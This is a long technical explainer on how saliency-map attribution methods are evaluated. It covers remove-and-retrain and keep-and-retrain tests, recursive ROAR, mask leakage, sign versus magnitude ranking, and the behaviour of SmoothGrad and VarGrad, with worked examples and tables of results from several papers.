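Statisticians have separately argued about retraining. A common way to measure a variable's importance is to shuffle its values among the examples and see how much worse the unchanged model predicts. Giles Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) criticise this in *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation* because shuffling creates combinations that don't occur in reality. (Giles Hooker is not the Sara Hooker who introduced ROAR.) In a table of children's ages and heights, it may produce a two-year-old who is 170 centimetres tall. No such child was in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate, and the measured importance depends on how it does so. In their simulations with correlated variables, shuffling overstated the importance of these variables in random forests and neural networks.

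The three models above show the same problem. They give the same outputs whenever $x_1 - 2x_2 - x_3 = 0$, which holds in all real examples. Setting $x_2$ to zero breaks this relation, and their outputs then differ.

Giles Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend measures that don't force the model to extrapolate, for example leaving a variable out and fitting a new model. In their subtitle they put it as a rule that variable importance needs at least one more model. This is the same reasoning that led Sara Hooker and her colleagues to retrain, and a short formula shows what it changes. Suppose a linear model with weights $w$ predicts its target perfectly. If we remove feature $j$, the squared error is

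$$L_{\text{old}} = w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j), \qquad L_{\text{new}} = w_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid x_{-j})\big]$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. Without retraining, the error depends on how much the feature varies. With retraining, it depends only on the part of this variation that the other features can't predict. If a pixel's neighbours predict 95 percent of its variance, retraining reduces the error from losing it by a factor of twenty. In the three-feature example, the other two features predict the third exactly, so the error is zero.

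$L_{\text{new}}$ is the right quantity for someone who wants to know which measurements are worth collecting. A hospital that can predict the result of one blood test from two others can skip that test. Recursive feature elimination serves a similar purpose, and the NeurIPS committee that accepted the paper by Hooker and colleagues asked them to mention the classic literature on it. The method repeatedly fits a model and discards the features that contribute least, until a small set remains. Retraining is part of the method because the aim is a good new model.

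A saliency map is usually meant to explain an existing model. If the hospital's model relies on the third blood test, a laboratory error in that test will change the model's predictions, even if a better-designed model could do without the test. An engineer looking for such weaknesses needs to know what the existing model does.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by adding the features in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the expected output. The calculation requires a way to fill in the features not yet added. Chen and colleagues describe filling them in without regard to the features already added as true to the model, and filling them in with values that fit those features as true to the data.

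An example with $z = 1$ and $n = 1$ has features 2, 1 and 0. For this example and $f = x_1 - x_2$, the two kinds of Shapley value are as follows.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True to the model | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| True to the data | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

In the first row, each feature is credited with what it contributes to the formula, so $x_3$ gets nothing. In the second row, $x_3$ gets a share because its value gives information about $z$, and therefore about the prediction, even though the model does not use $x_3$.

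Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. A loan applicant wants to know which features the lender's model uses, because changing any others won't change the decision. Biology researchers may want to know which genes are related to a drug response. They use the model only to find those genes, so it would be a mistake to overlook one because the model happened to use a correlated gene.

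The deletion test replaces a pixel with the mean colour regardless of its neighbours, so it resembles the first kind of Shapley value and shares its unrealistic inputs. ROAR is closer to the second kind, which is based on the best prediction that the remaining features allow, because a perfectly retrained model makes that prediction. ROAR therefore evaluates maps that describe a model by a standard that depends on the data. For example, the gradient of $x_1 - x_2$ is $(1, -1, 0)$, which describes the model exactly, but this map does worse than random in the retrained test with two features removed.

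### Recomputing the map after each retraining

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) tried to deal with redundancy. Their models classify text, so the features are tokens (words or parts of words), and they remove a token by replacing it with a special mask token. Ordinary ROAR computes the map once, from the original model, and uses that ranking at every removal fraction. If a film review contains both "terrible" and "awful" and the model relies on "terrible" alone, the map may rank "awful" near the bottom. After retraining without "terrible", the new model uses "awful" and its accuracy stays high.

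Their version, Recursive ROAR, computes a new map after each retraining:

1. Train a model and compute a map for every text.
2. Mask a small share of the tokens, those with the highest scores.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and compute new maps from it.
4. Mask the next share according to the new maps, and repeat until no tokens are left.

The second map should rank "awful" highly, since the second model depends on it, so the procedure removes "awful" next. If accuracy still doesn't fall below the level for random masking, redundancy is a much weaker explanation for the saliency method's poor result.

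In the three-feature example, the same saliency method scores worse than random under ordinary ROAR but gets the best possible score under recursive ROAR. The method ranks features by the size of their weight times their standard deviation. For $x_1 - x_2$ the scores are 1.41, 1 and 0, so both versions of ROAR remove $x_1$ first. Ordinary ROAR then removes $x_2$ and ends with an error of 0.5, below the random average of 0.67. Recursive ROAR recomputes the scores on the new model, $x_2 + x_3$, where the two remaining features score 1 and 1.41. It therefore removes $x_3$ and ends with an error of 1.

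Madsen and colleagues tested four importance measures on eight data sets. They used RoBERTa, a large pretrained transformer, and a recurrent network with attention, which reads a text in order and computes a weight for each token. The measures included the gradient, integrated gradients, and the attention weights, which many researchers had used as an explanation. The code, listed on Ecosyste.ms, covers film reviews from two collections, pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, hospital records, and simple questions about short stories.

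Madsen and colleagues also summarise each curve in a single number. They divide the area between the curves for random masking and the importance measure by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with every token masked. Random masking gets 0, and a measure whose removals immediately destroy all the information gets 1. One of ROAR's NeurIPS reviewers had asked for a single-number summary, and Hooker and colleagues had replied that they would consider it but that the curve sometimes contains additional information.

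They found that the faithfulness of an importance measure depends on both the model and the task, whereas earlier studies of saliency maps and attention had drawn more general conclusions. Results for integrated gradients on photographs with a ResNet-50 therefore shouldn't be applied to text, or vice versa.

Recursive ROAR reduces the problem of redundancy but strengthens the new-model objection. Only the first share of tokens is removed using a map of the original model, and each later share is removed using a map of a newly retrained model. In the three-feature example, the excellent final score came from removing $x_3$, which the original model ignored. The score therefore measures how the saliency method performs across a series of models, not how good any single map is.

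The result also depends on the size of the steps. If we remove two features at once in the example, the method cannot find the replacement, and the error is 0.5 again. Smaller steps catch more redundancy but require more training. We must also train the models one after another, because each map is computed from the previous model. For ordinary ROAR, Hooker and colleagues could compute all the maps in advance and train the networks in any order. As in ordinary ROAR, the positions of the masked tokens may reveal the label.

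*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) lists six requirements for a test of faithfulness. Two of them are that the test should measure a specific model on a single input, without using a proxy model, and that it should not require repeated training. Both versions of ROAR fail these two. The deletion test meets them but fails a third, that the model should only receive inputs like those it was trained on. Dropping whole patches from a vision transformer, as Jain and colleagues did, comes close to meeting all three.

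## Why do the base methods do worse than random removal after retraining?

Redundancy explains why accuracy falls so little after retraining, but it does not by itself explain why removing random pixels lowers accuracy more than removing the pixels a saliency map ranks highest. If every pixel's information were equally easy to recover from the remaining pixels, both kinds of removal would lower accuracy by the same amount. Either the map selects pixels whose information is easier to recover than average, as in the three-feature example, or the images altered using the map contain information that randomly altered images do not.

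Researchers have proposed three more specific explanations. The maps may be inaccurate. Ranking by signed score may leave informative pixels in the image, because pixels with large negative scores are ranked last. Or the retrained network may predict the label from the positions of the removed pixels, which is called mask leakage.

### Both ends of the ranking beat a random selection

When ROAR removes 90 percent of the pixels, the new network is trained on only the lowest-ranked tenth of each image, whereas in keep-and-retrain (KAR) at 10 percent it is trained on only the highest-ranked tenth. The next table compares the two tests, using results from Hooker and colleagues.

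| Method | ImageNet, top tenth (%) | ImageNet, bottom tenth (%) | Birdsnap, top tenth (%) | Birdsnap, bottom tenth (%) | Food 101, top tenth (%) | Food 101, bottom tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 63.60 | 63.53 | 37.24 | 38.12 | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.79 | 65.94 | 44.81 | 44.33 | 69.08 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 | 57.51 | 56.08 | 78.82 | 78.36 |
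| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 | 62.64 | 60.30 | 82.35 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 | 62.59 | 59.76 | 77.31 | 75.69 |

For the random baseline, "top" and "bottom" are just two random tenths, so the difference between them shows how much chance matters.

All three base estimators beat the random baseline on all three data sets, for both the top and bottom tenths. The top tenth is slightly more useful than the bottom tenth in all nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

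| If ... | Top tenth | Bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| the map is pure noise | same as random | same as random |
| the map ranks pixels from least to most informative | worse than random | better than random |
| the map ranks pixels from most to least informative | better than random | worse than random |
| both ends hold informative pixels with opposite signs | better than random | better than random |
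| the positions of the kept pixels reveal the label | better than random | better than random |

The maps are therefore neither noise nor simply reversed. They may be inaccurate in some other way, but inaccuracy alone doesn't predict that both ends of the ranking will be better than random.

The three-by-three image of a vertical bar shows how signed ranking produces the pattern. The gradient of the "vertical" score is positive at b and h, negative at d and f, and zero at the other five pixels. For a horizontal bar the signs are reversed. The five uninformative pixels are therefore in the middle of the ranking. If we keep only the top two pixels of each image, or only the bottom two, a new classifier can tell noise-free bars apart every time. If we keep two random pixels, they miss all four informative positions in 10 of 36 cases. The classifier has to guess in those cases, so its overall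 accuracy is about 86 percent. Mask leakage predicts the same result here, because a classifier that knew only which two positions remained could also tell the bars apart.

The Sobel filter helps separate the two explanations. It scores the strength of an edge, whichever side is brighter, so it has no informative negative scores. Yet both ends of its ranking beat random selection on all three data sets, by about 2 points on ImageNet and 6 to 8 on Birdsnap. Signed ranking can't explain this lead. It may arise because the pattern of missing pixels traces the outlines of objects, or because the kept pixels lie next to each other, which preserves small areas of texture. On Birdsnap, however, the base estimators beat random selection by 18 to 25 points, so most of their lead needs some other explanation.

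### The two tests rank the maps in opposite orders

A good map should do well in both tests. The next table shows the six signed maps on Food 101, again with a tenth of the pixels left.

| Map | Accuracy with the top tenth (%), higher is better | Accuracy with the bottom tenth (%), lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad on gradients | 83.30 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 83.27 | 82.90 |
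| Integrated gradients | 82.35 | 80.87 |
| Gradient | 78.82 | 78.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 77.31 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad on guided backpropagation | 71.44 | 69.19 |

The maps' order in KAR is exactly the reverse of their order in ROAR. On ImageNet and Birdsnap, the order is also reversed, except that the two SmoothGrad maps at or near the top swap places. Something about these maps raises accuracy whether the model is retrained on the highest-ranked pixels or the lowest-ranked ones, which improves their scores in KAR and worsens them in ROAR.

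In an appendix, Cai and colleagues dispute the 2019 conclusion that ROAR separates estimators better than KAR. They argue that the comparison mixed signed maps with squared scores and variances, which are never negative, and that these unsigned maps caused the wide range in ROAR. The published results largely support them. Among the six signed maps alone, accuracies span 5.5 points in ROAR and 4.1 in KAR on ImageNet, 17.3 and 12.5 on Birdsnap, and 14.0 and 11.9 on Food 101.

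The unsigned ensembles, which far outperformed everything else in ROAR, do poorly in KAR on ImageNet. When only the top tenth of the pixels is kept, SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients reaches 63.25 percent accuracy and VarGrad 53.38 percent, compared with 63.60 percent for the random baseline.

### Ranking by magnitude

Hooker and colleagues also tested squaring the scores of a single map before ranking the pixels. Squaring gives the same order as taking absolute values, so large negative scores move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Everything else about the test stays the same.

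Squaring the scores improved all three base estimators, so that removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy slightly more than random removal did. The effect was largest for guided backpropagation, where squaring lowered retrained accuracy at 90 percent removal by 8.43 ± 0.97 points. If this figure is for ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70.38 to about 62 percent, compared with 63.53 after random removal. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the magnitude of a score may be a far better indicator of importance than its direction.

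This makes sense for the gradient. A negative derivative means that brightening the pixel would lower the class score, not that the pixel is evidence against the class. In the vertical bar, replacing the dark pixel d with grey lowered the "vertical" score, so its darkness supports the prediction, but ranking by signed value puts d last.

Suppose we remove four of the nine pixels from noise-free images of both kinds of bar and train a new classifier.

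| How we select the four pixels | Removed from a vertical bar | Removed from a horizontal bar | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | b, h and two uninformative pixels | d, f and two uninformative pixels | 100 |
| Magnitude of the gradient | b, d, f and h | b, d, f and h | 50 |
| Random | any four | any four | 99.6 |

Random removal takes out all four informative pixels in only one of 126 images, leaving the classifier to guess. The gradients are exact in the first two rows, so the same correct map gets the best possible score when we rank pixels by magnitude and a below-random score when we rank them by signed value.

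In real photographs, squaring had a much smaller effect. It moved the base estimators from worse than random to slightly better, so the sign can fully explain why they did worse than random, but not why they were only slightly better after squaring. Squaring also changes which pixels are removed, and therefore how much a network could learn from the mask.

### How removal can make a pixel more informative

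Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2026) argue that ROAR depends on the unrealistic assumption that a good map finds *all* the features related to the label. They call the label information left after removal residual information, and consider the sign of the scores an important source of it.

Their analysis uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces our uncertainty about $B$. It is zero if the two are independent. They divide the features that are useful for recognising a class $y$ into primary evidence $S_1$ and secondary evidence $S_2$:

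$$I(S_1; y) > I(S_2; y) \gg 0, \qquad I(S_2; y^*) > I(S_2; y)$$

Secondary evidence helps in recognising $y$ but helps more in recognising another class $y^*$. A saliency map for $y$ may therefore give this evidence a negative score.

Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 images each, including cars and trucks. Large wheels are visible in 80 of the truck images, 40 of the car images, and no others. In a truck image, the wheels support the prediction, so they get positive scores and are among the first pixels we remove. In a car image, they are evidence for "truck", so they get negative scores and we leave them in.

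| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Truck images with visible wheels | 80 | 0 |
| Car images with visible wheels | 40 | 40 |
| Chance that an image with wheels shows a car | 1/3 | 1 |
| Mutual information between wheels and "car" (bits) | 0.043 | 0.145 |

A new network can now use wheels as a perfect sign of a car. Removal has made wheels more than three times as informative about the car class, although the wheels in the car images are unchanged.

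Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof uses an approximation and assumes that the shared feature is more common than the class itself, which isn't true of every shared feature. For example, if each class has 100 images and wheels appear in 40 truck images and 20 car images, then only 60 images have wheels. The information would still rise in this case, so the weakness is more in the proof than in the idea. The theorem also assumes that removal takes the feature out of every image of $y^*$ and leaves it in every image of $y$, which real maps will do only roughly.

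The extra information comes from the original network, not the photographs, because that network's prediction determines whether the wheels are removed. Hooker and colleagues also used that network's predictions to compute the maps for the test images, so the new network could use the same clue at test time.

### Why a supporting pixel can get a negative score

If a map explains the probability after the softmax, a pixel can raise the score of a class and still get a negative value in the map for that class. For example, one pixel might contribute 0.5 to the "car" score and 1 to the "truck" score.

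| | Car | Truck | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score without the pixel | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution of the pixel | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Class score with the pixel | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability without the pixel | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability with the pixel | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The pixel supports "car", but it supports "truck" more, so the probability of "car" falls. An accurate map of that probability must give the pixel a negative score. Cai and colleagues call such a pixel a weak positive contributor. If $\xi_y$ is its contribution to the score of class $y$, the condition is

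$$1 < \exp(\xi_y) < \mathbb{E}_{y^*\neq y}\big[\exp(\xi_{y^*})\big]$$

The average on the right is over the other classes, each weighted by its probability without the pixel. In the example, $\exp(0.5)$ is about 1.65. Without the pixel, "truck" has 73 percent of the probability that doesn't go to "car", and "bird" has 27 percent. The average is therefore $0.73 \times 2.72 + 0.27 \times 1 \approx 2.26$, and the condition holds.

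So blue (negative) areas on top of the object in a heatmap are not always a fault. However, the softmax argument can't explain the 2019 results, because Hooker and colleagues computed their maps from the class scores before the softmax. Negative scores in those maps must come from something else, such as dark pixels that support the class or features that lower the class score itself.

### Results on three small data sets

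Cai and colleagues then ran both tests with full retraining on three data sets of ten classes each. They used a simple convolutional network for MNIST, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, and an EfficientNet-B0 for STL-10, which has larger photographs than CIFAR-10. They kept 10 percent of the pixels in each image and averaged the accuracies over five training runs.

| Method | MNIST, keep (%) | MNIST, remove (%) | CIFAR-10, keep (%) | CIFAR-10, remove (%) | STL-10, keep (%) | STL-10, remove (%) |
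|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 78.62 | 78.62 | 63.34 | 63.34 | 60.19 | 60.19 |
| Gradient | 94.38 | 88.93 | 72.58 | 74.05 | 60.42 | 62.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 97.34 | 89.30 | 83.45 | 84.16 | 62.71 | 65.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 98.99 | 97.02 | 83.86 | 79.54 | 71.99 | 60.66 |

In the "remove" columns, where lower is better, every map scores worse than random removal, as in 2019. Only integrated gradients on STL-10 comes close, at 0.47 points behind a random baseline that varies by 0.83 points between trainings. That map also has the clearest difference between its top and bottom tenths. The top tenth is almost 12 points better than random pixels, and the bottom tenth is about as good as random. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the top and bottom tenths of all three maps beat random selection.

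Cai and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two tests. If the signs in a map are right, the pixels with the highest positive scores should be more useful than those with the most negative scores, so accuracy should be higher in KAR than in ROAR. Integrated gradients passes this check on all three data sets. The gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the tenth of pixels they score lowest is more useful than the tenth they score highest. This is evidence that the signs in those maps are inaccurate, which the theory of secondary evidence doesn't explain.

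The obvious test of the sign explanation is to rank the same maps by magnitude and retrain fully, but Cai and colleagues offer only thin evidence on this. They report a fully retrained result only in the caption to a photograph of the class "kite", which is not a class in any of the three data sets. According to the caption, magnitude-ranked integrated gradients has an accuracy 6 percent below random removal. The caption also puts KAR more than 20 percent ahead of ROAR for integrated gradients, but the gaps in the table are 2.0, 4.3 and 11.3 points.

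Their tables for magnitude ranking come from a test that takes less compute because it retrains only the network's last layer. The accuracies below are for images with 90 percent of the pixels removed, and lower is again better.

| Method | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | STL-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 32.87 | 19.12 | 15.30 |
| Gradient | 22.07 | 20.04 | 13.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 23.05 | 20.30 | 14.50 |
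| Integrated gradients | 11.35 | 19.65 | 13.16 |

Magnitude ranking beats random removal clearly on MNIST and slightly on STL-10, but not on CIFAR-10. The squaring experiment by Hooker and colleagues is better evidence that the sign matters, because it used full retraining and much larger data sets.

### Should integrated gradients win?

Cai and colleagues judge the tests partly by whether the results agree with theory. They expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, because it compares the image with an explicit reference, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, because it averages out noise. KAR gives this order on all three data sets. In ROAR, integrated gradients comes first of the three on STL-10 but last on MNIST. They take these results as support for KAR and as a sign that ROAR is distorted.

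This reasoning is close to circular, because researchers run these tests to find out which methods work in practice. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the right total, but not that each pixel gets the right share. Cai and colleagues themselves give the example of $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$ at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The two features are equal along the whole path from the reference to the point, so the gradient is always zero and so are both scores. The total is correct, since the function is zero at both ends. But setting either feature alone to zero would change the output from 0 to 1.

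The expectation also failed in one of Cai and colleagues' own experiments. On a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, with only the last layer retrained, the curves for integrated gradients were almost the same as for random selection in both removal orders. They concluded that integrated gradients had failed on this network, and suggested cancellation of this kind or long flat stretches along the path as possible causes. Both are plausible, but when ROAR gave integrated gradients a bad score, they blamed the test. A disagreement between theory and a test isn't enough to show which is wrong.

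Integrated gradients had another advantage in these experiments because its reference was the same value that replaced the removed pixels. The gradient and SmoothGrad don't use a reference, so the comparison with them is uneven.

MNIST shows how large the advantage can be. The digits are white on black, and only about a fifth of the pixels contain any ink. If the reference is black, integrated gradients gives every background pixel a score of zero. Removing these pixels changes nothing, because they are already black. KAR can therefore discard the background and keep only ink in the tenth of the pixels it retains, which fits its accuracy of 98.99 percent, compared with 99.04 percent on intact digits. ROAR removes the ink with positive scores first and then the background, leaving the ink with negative scores. That would explain why integrated gradients gets the worst ROAR score on MNIST.

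The magnitude-ranked result supports this account. Removing 90 percent of the pixels by magnitude would remove all the ink and leave a black square. Accuracy was 11.35 percent in all five repetitions. Exactly 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show a "1", so a classifier would get this accuracy by always predicting "1". A map that scored each pixel by its brightness would produce the same black squares and get the same excellent score on the retraining test without any access to the network.

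The effect should be weaker in photographs, where few pixels have exactly the replacement colour, but it may not disappear. On a ResNet-50 with only the last layer retrained, multiplying the gradient by the input raised the average gap between keeping and removing the top pixels from 2.84 to 13.04 points. Cai and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign of a better explanation, but part of the gain may come from the match between the multiplication and the replacement value.

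### Reading the label from the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, examine how much the positions of the removed pixels reveal. Their example is a task with two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good map marks the object, so removal leaves a grey patch on the same side. A new network can learn to classify every image correctly from the patch's position, and ROAR then gives the good map the worst possible score.

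The analysis treats the pixel values and the mask as separate sources of information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the altered image with the replacement values filled in. The test depends on $I(x';C)$, the information about the class in the altered image. This quantity sets upper and lower limits on the accuracy of the best possible classifier, but doesn't determine it exactly. With two equally common classes, 0 bits means 50 percent accuracy and 1 bit means 100 percent.

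We can count the information in $x'$ and $M$ together in two ways, starting with either one and adding what the other contributes:

$$I(M;C) + I(x';C\mid M) \;=\; I(x';C) + I(M;C\mid x')$$

Rearranging gives the result of Rong and colleagues:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(x';C\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(M;C\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

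The test should measure the feature information, which is what we learn about the class from the remaining pixel values once we know the mask. The mask information is what we learn about the class from the pixel positions alone. The mitigator is what we would still learn about the class from the mask after seeing the altered image, so it is large if the image hides the mask well.

If a single recognisable colour replaces the removed pixels, the mask is visible in the image. Seeing the mask separately then adds no information, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask information counts toward the outcome. In the left-or-right example, the feature information is 0 bits and the mask information is 1 bit, so the outcome is 1 bit and accuracy stays at 100 percent. If the replacement completely hid where the object had been, the mitigator would be 1 bit, the outcome 0 bits, and accuracy 50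 percent.

This also shows how a map can do worse than random removal. A random mask has nothing to do with the class, so its mask information is zero. With a recognisable replacement colour, the difference between a map $e$ and the random baseline $r$ is

$$I(x'_e;C) - I(x'_r;C) = I(M_e;C) - \big[I(x'_r;C\mid M_r) - I(x'_e;C\mid M_e)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the additional feature information that the map removes. If the mask carries more information about the class than this, the altered images are more informative than randomly altered ones, even if the map selected better pixels to remove.

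Rong and colleagues checked both conditions on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on the black-and-white masks alone, without the photographs' colours. The masks came from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and three ensembles of each. With masks from SmoothGrad on integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on full images. They then trained a small network to identify which pixels in an altered image were replacements. It made almost no mistakes when the data set's mean colour replaced the pixels, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

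A mask can contain this much information by tracing the object's shape, as the Sobel mask does, or by depending on the class that the original network predicted, as with the missing wheels in the truck images. Hooker and colleagues' results for SmoothGrad on integrated gradients are consistent with masks leaking information. On Birdsnap, its top tenth gives 65.36 percent accuracy and its bottom tenth gives 64.54, while whole photographs give only 66.65. But we don't know how well masks alone would separate the bird species in Birdsnap or the thousand classes of ImageNet, which are harder to tell apart by shape than the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

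Mask leakage also explains why KAR and ROAR rank maps in opposite orders. A revealing mask raises accuracy in both tests, which improves the map's score in KAR and worsens it in ROAR. Rong and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. Among four versions of integrated gradients, SmoothGrad was best when they removed the least important pixels first and worst when they removed the most important first. Across all eight methods, the rankings from the two removal orders were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01.

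They then replaced each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the mask much harder to see, and retrained again. The correlation rose to 0.61, and SmoothGrad on integrated gradients became the best of the four in both orders. The maps and their rankings of the pixels had not changed, so neither inaccurate scores nor wrong signs can explain why that method had come last in ROAR. But the correlation only compares the methods with each other, so it can't be used to determine whether any of them did better than random removal.

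### How much do inaccurate maps contribute?

The best evidence that the maps are inaccurate comes from experiments that ranked pixels by the magnitude of their scores, so informative pixels weren't ranked last just because their scores were negative. Shah and colleagues did this for the gradient and found that, on standard ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were often more useful for classification than those with the largest. For a standard ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes, images that kept only the top pixels looked like those that kept only the bottom ones. For a robust ResNet-18, only the top pixels showed the salient parts of the photograph.

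Mask leakage could affect these comparisons too, because Shah and colleagues trained two networks for each comparison, and each saw different masks. If the images keep half of their pixels, one mask is the inverse of the other, so both reveal the same information. But the negative scores appeared when the images kept less than about 40 percent of their pixels, and then one mask can reveal more than the other. An explanation based on leakage would also have to account for why the gradients of robust networks did well in the same test, since a mask that outlines the object should reveal at least as much.

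Inaccuracy therefore probably plays a part for the gradient on standard networks. The evidence for it is weaker for integrated gradients, because the method's signs pass the check that Cai and colleagues propose, and its top tenth is better than its bottom tenth on all six data sets in the two studies. We can't yet tell how much of the deficit each of the three explanations accounts for, since squaring the scores changes both the masks and the order of the pixels. An experiment could separate the effect of the sign from that of the mask by ranking the same maps by signed value and by magnitude, and testing each ranking with a visible and a hidden mask and full retraining. If a map ranked by magnitude still did no better than random removal when the mask was hidden, only redundancy and inaccuracy would be left to explain it.

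## Does a good score after retraining show that a map is informative about the model?

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored far better than both SmoothGrad and random removal in the 2019 remove-and-retrain (ROAR) experiments. Whether that makes them good explanations of the original network depends on why they scored well.

### Squaring and averaging

Hooker and colleagues found that neither averaging nor squaring alone did much better than random removal. SmoothGrad, which only averages, mostly did worse, and squaring a single map did only slightly better.

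Hooker and colleagues also noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered more widely over the image. The formulas don't require this, and they left the reason to future work.

The two ensembles score so similarly because their formulas differ only by the square of SmoothGrad, which is the mean of the noisy gradients. For many images, this mean is much smaller than the mean of the squared gradients, so the extra term has little effect.

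This may also explain why neither ingredient is enough on its own. Suppose a pixel's score is normally distributed across noisy copies, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for a pixel on the bird and 1 for a background pixel. If the copies are independent, the chance that the bird pixel ranks higher is as follows:

| Score used for the ranking | Chance that the bird pixel ranks higher (%) |
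|---|---|
| One signed score | 50 |
| Mean of 15 signed scores (SmoothGrad) | 50 |
| One squared score | 70 |
| Mean of 15 squared scores (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 99 |

Signed scores cancel out, so averaging them doesn't help. A single squared score gives some information about the size of the variation but is very unreliable, while the average of fifteen is reliable. The invented numbers reproduce the order of the real results, except that they don't account for signed maps doing *worse* than random. They also rest on the assumption that scores vary more on the bird, which is the part that needs explaining.

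The keep-and-retrain results suggest that the ensembles find the informative part of many photographs. The next table shows accuracy after retraining with only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels kept, using the gradient as the base estimator.

| Method | Birdsnap, top tenth (%) | Birdsnap, bottom tenth (%) | Food 101, top tenth (%) | Food 101, bottom tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
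| Random baseline | 37.24 | 38.12 | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32 | 12.40 | 73.05 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 55.03 | 9.23 | 74.24 | 15.69 |

On these two data sets, the top tenth is better than random and the bottom tenth is much worse, as we'd expect from a map that ranks informative pixels first. Mask leakage could raise the accuracy for the top tenth, but it can't explain the low accuracy for the bottom tenth. The ImageNet results are less clear, since neither ensemble's top tenth is better than random pixels.

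But a map can find the bird without explaining the classifier, because a separate bird detector could produce the same pixel ranking without access to the network.

### Is VarGrad independent of the gradient?

In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) worked out what the ensembles compute. They claim that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient of the class score.

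With a single feature, the argument takes two lines. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient and $\epsilon$ random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For small noise,

$$g(x+\epsilon) \approx g(x) + g'(x)\,\epsilon$$

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[g(x+\epsilon)\big] \approx g'(x)^2\,\sigma^2$$

The gradient at the image itself, $g(x)$, is the same for every noisy copy, so it adds nothing to the variance. What remains is the rate at which the gradient changes. With many pixels, the leading term for pixel $i$ is

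$$\sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

VarGrad therefore gives a high score to a pixel whose influence depends on its own value or the values of other pixels. Take the model $S = x_1x_2 + 5x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1). Its gradient is (1, 1, 5), so the third feature has the most influence. VarGrad gives $(\sigma^2, \sigma^2, 0)$ and ranks that feature last, because its influence never changes. SmoothGrad-Squared gives $(1+\sigma^2, 1+\sigma^2, 25)$ and ranks it first. The two methods can thus rank features in opposite orders, even though they nearly agree on photographs.

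VarGrad is independent of the gradient but still depends on the model. The second derivatives come from the same network, and retraining that network would change them. Its independence from the gradient means we can't explain VarGrad's success by calling it a cleaner version of the gradient map.

The derivation assumes a smooth function, but a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, whose second derivatives are zero. The variance in such a network comes from noise that switches units on or off. Seo and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that networks can approximate smooth functions. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the full series in practice, and they only conjecture that higher derivatives are related to sensible explanations.

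Their other claim, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, seems wrong. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over normally distributed noise added to the image, which is Gaussian smoothing. They find that this average equals the gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, and see no smoothing term in it, but the whole series is the expansion of the smoothed gradient. SmoothGrad smooths a pixel's score across slightly different versions of the image, not across neighbouring pixels.

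### Random pixels and random blocks

Removing a solid region destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels, because a network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours. In the 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Song, Cha and Seo measured this effect on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They removed either random pixels or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

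| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels (%) | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random block (%) | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

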